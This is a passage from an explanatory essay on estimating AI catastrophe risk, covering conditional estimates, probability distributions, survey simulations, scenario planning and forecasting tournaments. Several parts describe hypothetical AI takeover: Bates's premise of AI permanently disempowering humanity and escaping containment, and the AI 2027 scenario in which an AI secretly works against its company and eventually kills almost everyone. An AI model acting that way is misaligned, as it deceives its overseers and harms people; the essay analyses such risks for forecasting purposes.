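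The error can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose that we don't know whether a government is competent or careless, that the two are equally likely, and that the risk is 10% under a competent government and 50% under a careless one, whether or not it pauses. If competent governments pause 60% of the time and careless ones 10%, the risk is about 16% given a pause and 38% without one. The risk is lower given a pause only because governments that pause are more likely to be competent.

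Both distortions could affect the estimates for Plans A to E. In Alexander's account of *AI 2040*, the US government proposes the deal after a series of shocks like the one caused by Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities. Bayesian Investor also expects that it will take a rising series of alarms to scare governments into an agreement. A world with Plan A may therefore be one in which AI has turned out to be unusually dangerous. But its governments can also cooperate for ten years, so they would probably handle other problems well too. Greenblatt's 68-point gap between Plans A and E could overstate or understate the plan's own effect, depending on which matters more. Even speaker A's figures, in which an agreement cut the risk from 60% to 10%, measure the agreement's effect only if A thinks an agreement is equally likely however dangerous AI is.

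*Conditional prediction markets* have the same problem. Traders might buy tickets that pay £1 if an AI disaster costs more than a trillion dollars, and get their money back if governments don't pause. The ticket price estimates the chance of a disaster given a pause. If the 2,000 worlds ended in this kind of disaster instead of doom, a well-informed market would price these tickets at about 35p, and tickets for a world without a pause at about 32p. A minister who chose the policy with the cheaper ticket would reject a pause that halves the risk.

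Prices in conditional prediction markets would measure the effect of a pause on AI risk if governments decided by lottery whether to pause, because the decision would then be unrelated to how dangerous AI is. They would also come close if traders already knew everything relevant that ministers would know when they decided. But no government will decide by lottery, and ministers would probably act on secret briefings or on incidents that happen after the trading. Forecasters who answer conditional questions in tournaments face the same difficulty, unless the organisers tell them to assume that somebody imposes the policy on the world as it is.

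One remedy is to estimate the risk separately for each kind of world, as one commenter did by splitting the risk of takeover by whether scheming arises. The first two rows of the table do this, and comparing the figures within either row gives the true effect of a pause. But a forecaster has to guess which hidden facts matter. If she separates hard worlds from easy ones but forgets that competent governments are more likely to pause, her estimates will still be partly distorted.

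The other remedy is to model how the policy would work. The AI Futures Project changed its model in 2026 to explicitly simulate the training of the leading AI system, which lets the group estimate what would happen if a policy reduced the computing power available for AI development. The forecasters can lower only that input, so the result doesn't depend on why a government might have adopted the policy. But the model has to be right about how computing power affects progress, and its result is a delay in years, which someone still has to convert into a change in risk.

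## Ranges and full distributions in place of one figure

A forecaster who thinks the risk depends on whether AI is hard or easy to make safe can publish the risk in each case and the probability of each case, instead of averaging the two. The result is a *distribution*, a spread of probability over possible levels of risk, which can show whether it is worth finding out more before acting.

Suppose Nora is sure that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 41%. She thinks of it as a coin toss that hasn't happened yet, so no amount of study would change her figure. Omar thinks AI is equally likely to be hard to make safe, which would put the risk at 80%, or easy, which would put it at 2%. His average is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.02, which is also 41%.

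A government asks both of them whether it should build superintelligence now or never. Score a good outcome as 100 points, a catastrophe as −200 and not building as 0. (The points are invented, and many people would score a catastrophe far lower.) At a risk of 41%, building is worth

$$0.59 \times 100 - 0.41 \times 200 = 59 - 82 = -23$$

so Nora and Omar both advise against it. Only the average risk enters the sum, which is why expected-value reasoning treats them alike.

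Now suppose that a few years of research would reveal whether AI is hard or easy to make safe. Nora expects to learn nothing useful. Omar expects to learn one of two things:

| What Omar learns | Risk | Value of building | Best choice | Value of the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to make safe | 80% | −140 | Don't build | 0 |
| AI is easy to make safe | 2% | 94 | Build | 94 |

The two results are equally likely, so deciding after the research yields 47 points on average, compared with 0 for deciding now. Economists call this gain the *value of information*. Omar should accept any delay that loses him fewer than 47 points, and Nora shouldn't accept a delay that loses her any points.

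The gain depends on the stakes as well as the distribution. With these scores, building breaks even at a risk of 33%, which lies between Omar's 2% and 80%, so the research can change his advice. If a catastrophe scored −10,000, the break-even risk would be about 1%. Omar would then advise against building even in the easy case, so learning which case he was in would have no value. Research that lowered the risk could still be very valuable.

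As with the fair and biased coins, new evidence would change only one of the two estimates. If a government built one such system safely and planned another with a separate risk of the same size, Nora would still say 41%, but Omar would say about 15%.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

Alex Bates tried to estimate a distribution for AI risk in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, for arguments that would change its estimates about AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if AGI is invented. Bates argued that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

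The essay adapts Carlsmith's six premises. It assumes that AGI exists, drops the 2070 deadline and leaves out catastrophes that people deliberately tell an AI to cause. Bates surveyed 42 people about these steps. They were readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| Step, given AGI and the rows above | Average answer |
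|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are at first much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to permanently disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
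| Product | 18.7% |

Bates thought the 18.7% was misleading because it ignores how much the answers varied, and took the remedy from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. Multiplying best guesses about planets and the origin of life suggests that the universe is full of civilisations, but we could easily be alone if any one of those factors might be tiny. Bates quotes Scott Alexander's illustration: if God tossed a coin and made 10 billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average would be 5 billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising.

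Bates's simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and did this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Low results are common because a single low answer pulls a product down much further than a single high answer can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%.

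Bates concluded that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, a lesson that applies to Omar. According to the essay, the most useful question is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. The self-described experts put the chance that containment would fail at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two.

The simulation probably doesn't describe anything research could discover, though. One reader of the essay pointed out that the method would give the same results whether every respondent was certain of a single figure, like Nora, or torn between two, like Omar. Bates had asked each person for one number per step, and some complained that this kept them from answering accurately. The spread therefore shows how much the 42 respondents disagreed, and it shows how uncertain the danger is only if each person's answer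 is equally likely to be true.

Another reader noted that the same overall risk can come from many distributions. A 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball could come from an even split between an urn with a 1% risk and one with a 19% risk, or from a 10% chance of an urn with a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of one with a 0.1% risk. Until someone says what differs between the urns, and whether anyone can affect which urn we get, the distribution doesn't help us decide what to do.

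### Which average to act on

The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, which is the *geometric mean of odds* of the 5,000 products. To calculate it, convert each probability $p_i$ to odds $o_i$, multiply the $n$ odds together, take the $n$th root, and convert the result back:

$$o_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \qquad o = (o_1 o_2 \cdots o_n)^{1/n} \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

Omar's 80% and 2% correspond to odds of 4 and 1/49. The square root of their product is 2/7, which is a probability of 22%. A government that acted on that figure would build superintelligence, because 22% is below the break-even risk of 33%. But Omar's beliefs imply an average loss of 23 points from building it. To choose well, he has to use the ordinary mean of the two probabilities.

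Several readers made this objection. One used Bates's results, which gave a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percentage points, to the overall probability of catastrophe, and 2.7% is more than 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 products was 9.65%.

Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared more that people look at the whole distribution. There is a respectable case for the geometric mean when combining several people's forecasts of the same event. But Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who usually recommends it, uses the ordinary mean for models whose assumptions rule each other out, as Omar's hard and easy worlds do.

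The random sampling didn't lower the ordinary mean. If the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1 X_2 \cdots X_6] = \mathbb{E}[X_1]\,\mathbb{E}[X_2]\cdots\mathbb{E}[X_6]$$

Here $X_1$ to $X_6$ are the randomly chosen answers and $\mathbb{E}$ is the ordinary mean. A reader predicted that multiplying the six ordinary means would reproduce the simulated result, and Bates did the calculation and got 9.74%. The 18.7% in the table is higher because Bates had averaged the answers to each step using the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to answers very close to 0% or 100%.

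The independence assumption is harder to defend. A reader imagined Aida, who gives each of six steps a 10% probability, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. Drawing each step at random from one or the other gives a mean of only 2.6%, because most draws include at least one of Aida's low answers. Drawing separately for each step makes sense if each of them is right about some steps and wrong about others, but not if they disagree about one underlying matter, such as how capable AI will be, that affects every step.

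As a check, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead of mixing answers from different respondents. The ordinary mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates considered this error tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers, rising to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each step.

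The survey therefore suggests a wide, lopsided spread of opinion, but the averages relevant to a decision are roughly 10% to 17%, close to the Future Fund's original 15%. After that fund closed, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, ran a successor contest in 2023. It gave the essay a third prize of $25,000, without endorsing every argument in it. Jason Schukraft of Open Philanthropy said the winning entries as a group hadn't changed the judges' views very much.

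### "Somewhere between X and Y"

Most people have no simulation to draw on, but they can still give a range, as Shane Legg did in 2011 when he said 5% to 50%. Such a range could mean that the speaker thinks new evidence might move the estimate anywhere within it, that the estimate changes from day to day, as Christiano's did, or that the range covers what well-informed people believe. Only the first is a reason to wait for research.

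The ends of a range don't determine its average either. If every risk from 1% to 50% is equally likely, the mean is about 25%. If every doubling is equally likely, so that the risk is as likely to be between 1% and 2% as between 10% and 20%, the mean is about 12%. The value of research also depends on how likely each part of the range is. If Omar thought the easy case 90% likely, his range would still run from 2% to 80%, but the research would be worth 14 points to him instead of 47. Someone with imprecise credences, who declines to weight the values within the range, has no single figure for what research is worth.

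One way to make a range useful is to start from the decision it will inform. *High level overview on how to go about estimating p doom*, by a doctoral researcher who models AI risk, recommends first finding the levels of risk at which people would choose differently. If they would make the same choice at any risk between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, they don't need a more precise estimate. If a threshold falls among the plausible estimates, they should consider whether more analysis is worth the effort, and perhaps split the question into parts that different experts can answer. The writer concedes that setting the thresholds is the much harder task.

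*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that the details of the distribution of p(doom) forecasts matter less to policymakers than the level of risk they would consider unacceptable. Omar's government considered any risk above 33% unacceptable. That threshold depends on how the government scores success and catastrophe, so better forecasting wouldn't settle a disagreement about it.

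One objection to very wide ranges is that they are almost uninformative. Cosmos Institute raises a similar objection to the spread between experts, whose estimates run from 0% to 99%. It argues that if a roomful of cardiologists looked at the same scans and gave chances of heart failure from 0.1% to 99%, people would doubt the cardiologists. The comparison is a little unfair, since cardiologists have seen many hearts fail. It also doesn't count against one person who gives a wide range because the evidence is thin. Omar's range is nearly as wide as possible, and it correctly leads him to wait if research can show which end is right. If nobody can do that research, he has to rely on his average of 41%.

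### How readers react to a range

Experts may avoid giving ranges for fear of looking uninformed. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether ranges and other statements of uncertainty reduce trust, in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, others the figure with a numerical range, and others the figure with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust in the number and the people behind it.

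The table shows the combined results of all four experiments. Each effect is the difference, in standard deviations, from readers who saw no uncertainty.

| What readers saw with the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying the figure is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range had a small effect on trust in the number and no detectable effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence reduced both kinds of trust more. In the fourth experiment, on migration to the UK, people's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the figure but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. The team also ran a test with 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain, by 0.19 standard deviations, but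 didn't significantly reduce trust in the figure or the statisticians.

In the third experiment, printing a range beside the central figure didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but printing a range instead of the figure reduced trust by about a third of a standard deviation. In the second, halving or doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain readers thought the figure was. If the same holds for AI risk, many people may see a p(doom) of "5% to 50%" as about as uncertain as one of "20% to 25%".

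These experiments concerned facts that somebody could in principle check, whereas p(doom) is a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested a forecast as well in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a figure for how many older people with COVID-19 need hospital care. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. They then gave 2,309 people in the UK either the past week's average daily deaths or a forecast for the coming week, such as 591 a day with a range from 371 to 1,081. The range didn't significantly reduce trust in the number or the source in either case. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study with a different result, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed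 less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

Neither team studied AI risk, and no comparable experiment on p(doom) is known, though one may exist. The COVID-19 results may not apply to p(doom). The top of the range for the coming week's deaths was about three times the bottom, compared with forty times for Omar's range. Readers could also check the COVID-19 forecast within days, which is not possible with Omar's range.

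## Scenarios published without probabilities

A forecaster who can't defend a probability or a range of probabilities can describe several possible futures without saying how likely each one is. Climate scientists were already arguing in 2001 about whether that is good enough.

### Forty futures and no odds

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which contained 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Its writers used six computer models to turn four storylines about population, economic growth and technology into figures. In one of the six most prominent scenarios, the world emits about 30 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100, and in another it emits 5.2 billion. The writers gave none of the scenarios a probability.

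Emissions depend on what billions of people choose to buy, build and vote for, and the writers thought it highly uncertain that any single path would come about. They also borrowed a method from the oil company Shell, whose planners pick a few fundamental uncertainties, write a story for each way these might turn out, and usually leave out probabilities. All 40 scenarios assumed that governments would take no new action on climate change, as the IPCC's instructions required, so any probabilities would have been conditional on that assumption, like those in AI forecasts that assume progress at full speed.

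Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, objected in *Nature* in 2001 to publishing scenarios without probabilities. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely an outcome is as well as how bad, and that readers would supply their own probabilities if the experts didn't. Two of the scenario writers, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that scientists should study every potential outcome and not "try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

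The scenario writers had said only that the six prominent scenarios were "equally sound", and denied that this meant equally likely. Readers supplied their own probabilities. Within weeks, two climate scientists who needed probabilities for their warming projections had treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. According to a 2007 review by the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, many later users either counted how many scenarios gave a particular result or assumed that every value in the range was equally likely. These methods can give different answers. Suppose six scenarios lead to warming of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5°C, and a planner wants the chance of more than 3.5°C. Counting scenarios gives two out of six, or 33%. Spreading the probability evenly between 2 and 5°C gives 50%.

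The review also examined reasons for leaving probabilities out. One was that a complex scenario has no clear boundary, so nobody can say exactly what its probability would cover. For such scenarios, the reviewers suggested rough terms such as "more likely". Another was that users should judge the probabilities themselves. The reviewers thought this reasonable when the users are a few well-informed officials who helped to build the scenarios. But when thousands of strangers will use them, the developers often know more than the users, and leaving out probabilities withholds that information.

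A more serious reason was *reflexivity*, meaning that a published scenario, like a published p(doom), can change what happens. The reviewers doubted that this mattered much for global emissions, because the scenarios would have to strongly influence readers who themselves strongly influence emissions. They also saw no reason why adding a probability should make the problem worse. But they took the concern more seriously when scenario writers work closely with the officials who decide national policy. AI is closer to that case, because a few companies and governments make many of the important decisions. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, considered such reactions largely impossible to predict and suggested combining scenarios with conditional probabilities.

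Some opponents of probabilities thought that nobody could estimate them for social and economic events. The reviewers replied that people routinely make probabilistic projections of population and economic growth, but admitted that nobody does this well for technological innovation, which is mostly what a forecast of AI risk requires.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate researchers later adopted a new set of pathways, which also came without probabilities. In the highest, RCP8.5, emissions rise throughout the century. Scientific American reported that climate studies often called it "business as usual", meaning what would happen if the world carried on as it was.

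Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, urged researchers to stop presenting RCP8.5, the worst-case scenario, as the most likely outcome. They considered it highly unlikely and thought about 3°C of warming by 2100 was a more realistic baseline. Some experts also worried that an unreasonably bleak scenario would make climate targets look harder to reach than they were, much as critics of p(doom) worry that the number makes people fatalistic.

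Other scientists disputed this. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, criticised the article on the day it appeared and noted that people typically cited a range of 3–5°C for business as usual. A few months later, the Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* announced a paper in which three of its associates argued that RCP8.5 was the closest match to past emissions and to those expected by 2050. Critics replied that two of the newer mid-range scenarios matched better. Part of the disagreement was over which date to use, since a pathway that is a good guide to 2050 can be a poor one to 2100.

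The episode supports Schneider's prediction, because readers treated an extreme scenario as the expected one. A published probability might not have prevented this, since people drop qualifications when they repeat a figure, but it would have given critics something to quote. Climate scientists are now dropping the old worst and best cases as they prepare the next United Nations reports, according to KSAT's *The worst climate future is less likely*. They still haven't settled how to handle probabilities. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) appeared a quarter of a century after the IPCC declined to assign any.

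### Scenarios of AI

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic described three cases that differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and economic disruption. In the intermediate case, a catastrophe is plausible, but enough research can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and people must not build very advanced AI. Anthropic gave the cases no probabilities because it didn't know which was true, and it hoped its research would help to find out.

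"Core Views on AI Safety" gives Anthropic a different job in each scenario. In the intermediate scenario, the company would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them. In the pessimistic scenario, it would gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and raise the alarm. This is more useful to a research manager than a percentage, but it doesn't show how much effort each job deserves. Dario Amodei's later estimate of a 25% chance that things go really badly doesn't show this either, because it combines the chance of each scenario with a guess about how people will respond.

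*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a single story until the autumn of 2027 and then splits into two endings. A fictional American company finds signs that its most advanced AI is working against it, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee keeps using it, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other it switches to systems that are easier to monitor, and people keep control, but a tiny group holds enormous power. The story gives neither ending a probability. Its writers developed it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they gave probabilities for the dates of technical milestones in separate research papers.

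Many readers took the title as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The group later added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year and its median dates were somewhat later. If the chances are 20% for 2027, 15% for each of the next three years and 35% for later, then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that the event happens in a different year.

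The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired on behalf of about thirty countries, describes three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and calls all of them plausible. Progress might slow or stop because of a shortage of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI systems speed up AI research. An international panel can more easily agree on the word "plausible" than on three percentages, but a reader can't tell whether it means 5% or 50%. Rapid progress since the report came out in February 2026 has made an early plateau less likely, but readers have no published probability to revise.

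*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), by Pavel and colleagues, describes eight futures. It was published by RAND, an American research institute that advises governments. The futures differ mainly in how concentrated AGI development is and who gains power from it, so the United States grows stronger in some and weaker in others. They are illustrations for national security planners and have no probabilities. Ryan Greenblatt's Plans A to E are also scenarios, but he estimated the risk for some of them.

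### What a story adds and what its details cost

Unlike a probability, a scenario can show who makes a decision and what they know at the time. In *AI 2027*, for example, an oversight committee must decide whether to keep using an AI system that may be misaligned, with ambiguous evidence and a Chinese rival a few months behind. Readers who doubt the story can point to the step that seems wrong, perhaps because they think no company would keep using a system it suspected of being misaligned. If they find the story convincing, they can ask who should sit on such a committee and whether the law should require the company to report its suspicions.

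Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario contains 20 details, and each has a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones are, the chance that all 20 are right is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. With 40 details it is about 1.5%. Yet readers often find a more detailed story more likely, like the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment who thought a woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program gives the example of a five-metre rise in sea level this century. Planners may need to consider it because the damage would be enormous, but users may think it much likelier than it is, either because it's vivid or because they assume experts wouldn't have included an unlikely scenario.

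One solution is to treat a scenario as an example of a group of similar futures. *AI 2027* would then stand for every future in which companies automate AI research quickly and don't notice in time that the systems have aims the companies didn't intend. This group is far more probable than the exact story, because it includes futures that differ in details such as whether the committee has eight members or ten. But someone has to decide which details are essential, and readers who decide differently will disagree about how likely the scenario is, even if they agree about AI.

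Edward Parson, the law professor who led the American review, disputed the idea that scenario writers can avoid judging probabilities. In *Useful Global-Change Scenarios* (2008), he argued that a writer who calls a scenario "plausible" has already judged it likely enough to include and has hidden that judgement. He thought that stating probabilities would make it easier to publish extreme cases, which scenario writers rarely published although they often matter most to decision-makers. A writer can include a dreadful future more comfortably if it is labelled as having a 1% chance. The IPCC's 40 scenarios had left out "disaster" scenarios. Writers of AI scenarios can't leave out disasters, because disasters are what people are arguing about.

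### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Some planners use *decision making under deep uncertainty*, an approach developed partly at RAND, to choose policies without first agreeing on probabilities. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, call uncertainty "deep" when decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. People who argue about AI often disagree about all three. Knightian uncertainty is narrower because it concerns only the missing probabilities.

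Lempert and colleagues contrast two ways of choosing a policy. In the usual one, *predict-then-act*, experts estimate probabilities and policymakers choose the option with the best average result. In the alternative, *assess-risk-of-policy*, analysts start with the options, test each one in many possible futures, identify those in which it fails, and look for cheap changes that would prevent the failure. They want a *robust* option, one that does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. They ask only afterwards how likely the bad futures would have to be before another option became better.

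Bates reported the spread of 5,000 combinations of survey answers about AI risk. Analysts could instead take the same combinations, pick out those in which a policy fails, and look for what these have in common.

The table applies the method to three futures like Anthropic's. "Staged development" means companies build stronger systems step by step while governments prepare to stop them if tests go badly. The scores, from 0 to 100, are invented. The last column shows, for each option, the largest gap between its score and the best score in the same future.

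| Option | Safety is easy | Safety takes hard work | Safety is out of reach | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Staged development | 85 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Immediate halt | 30 | 50 | 80 | 70 |

Staged development is the best option only if safety takes hard work, but it's never more than 20 points below the best. Write $e$ for the probability that safety is easy. Full speed scores 15 points more than staged development in that case and 60 points fewer in either of the others, so it has the better average only if

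$$15e > 60(1-e)$$

which means that $e$ is above 80%. An immediate halt has a better average than staged development only if the chance that safety is out of reach is above 60%, and sometimes the chance must be as high as 73%. Two ministers can therefore put the chance that safety is easy at 10% and 70% and still agree on staged development, as long as neither thinks it more than 60% likely that safety is out of reach. They have to judge whether their probabilities cross those limits, which is easier than agreeing on the probabilities.

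Staged development scores 60 in the worst future only if somebody notices the danger in time. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, give an example in which this is realistic. Engineers don't know how far the sea will rise after 2050, but flood defences take years to plan and can last more than 50 years. A coastal authority can take some steps now, keep other options open, and decide in advance which warning signs will trigger the next stage. It can use decades of sea-level measurements to spot those signs.

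AI may not give comparable warnings. Anthropic noted in its 2023 document that its most pessimistic cases might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Without a warning, staged development might score 5 instead of 60 in the worst future. The largest shortfall for staged development would then rise to 75 points, compared with 70 for an immediate halt. A halt would also have the higher average score if the probability that safety is out of reach exceeded a threshold between 29% and 42%, depending on how the remaining probability was split between the other two futures. The case for staged development therefore depends heavily on whether tests can reveal a dangerous system before it's too late to stop it.

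These limits also depend on the scores, as the break-even risk did for Omar's government. Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach requires subjective judgements. Analysts choose the models, futures and options, and may leave out the future in which their favourite option fails. But Lempert and colleagues doubt that experts' probabilities are a safer basis, because policymakers tend to believe whichever estimates fit their values and priorities. They also accept that predict-then-act probably works better when people can do little to protect themselves against several dangers at once.

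Governments with limited budgets often have no option that does well in every scenario. Suppose an official can pay for defences against engineered pathogens or for research on controlling AI systems, but not both, and neither project helps with the other danger. If the pathogen project would prevent 10 units of damage in its scenario and the AI project would prevent 30 in the other, the official should choose the pathogen project only if its scenario is more than three times as likely. The official therefore has to estimate how likely the scenarios are relative to each other, but not the probability of either one.

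## What forecasting tournaments found when people compared numbers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that works with Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people how likely several such dangers were, including AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war. Some participants were experts on a particular threat, and the others were *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate.

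According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce good estimates that both groups could accept, but on most of the dangers the groups never reached agreement.

### Separate questions for catastrophe and extinction

The tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022, with participants working in teams to refine their forecasts. Each team also explained its reasons in writing, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

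Tournaments normally reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for dates after 2030 the institute used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest got the highest scores. There is some evidence that people who do well at this also forecast near-term events well, but nobody knows whether they are better at forecasting distant ones.

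The institute asked separately about two AI disasters, each by three dates. These are the medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, as the institute and Rose Hadshar reported them:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
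| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The figures in this table that could be quoted as a "probability of doom" range from one in a million to 12%. The experts' figures for 2100 are six to eight times the superforecasters'. But the superforecasters' figure for extinction is 3,800 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, so a figure quoted without its date omits the most important information.

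Superforecasters' ranking of AI and nuclear weapons also depended on the severity of the event. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They would find this puzzling if people had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts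 for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely believes that the danger will come with much stronger AI would give the same forecasts.

One participant later wrote that arguing about a well-defined version of p(doom) had been frustrating, but had shown that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century. A survey the institute ran after the tournament partly supports this. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered it, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% under the same condition.

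By the law of total probability, the unconditional risk of extinction can't be less than the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the risk if it arrives by then. Someone who held both of the superforecasters' median figures, 0.225% unconditionally and 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, could therefore put the chance of AGI by 2070 no higher than 22.5%. (The two medians may belong to different people, so this is only a rough guide to the group.) If that person became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the risk would rise only to 1%, half the experts' unconditional figure. The groups also disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be.

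The experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about what to do. The institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these threats, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear war first and AI second. They may have thought that AI was short of money at the time, even though nuclear war deserved more in total. Someone who knew only that the experts' probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters' would probably not have guessed that the two groups would spend the next $10,000 so similarly.

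The people who scored best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risks. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. This would be a reason to prefer the lower numbers if these scores measured long-range accuracy. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so they may have known what their friends thought.

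### Checking the forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to AI's actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

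| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example, and the experts more so. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that individual participants in both groups failed to beat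 two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

The institute had hoped these scores would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. But people's accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and the most accurate quarter of participants was not systematically more or less worried than the rest. This is a limited test, because only some of the questions concerned AI and none ran for more than about three years, compared with 78 years for the risk by 2100. Still, the result weakens the argument that the superforecasters' 0.38% must be better than the experts' 3% because superforecasters have a better record.

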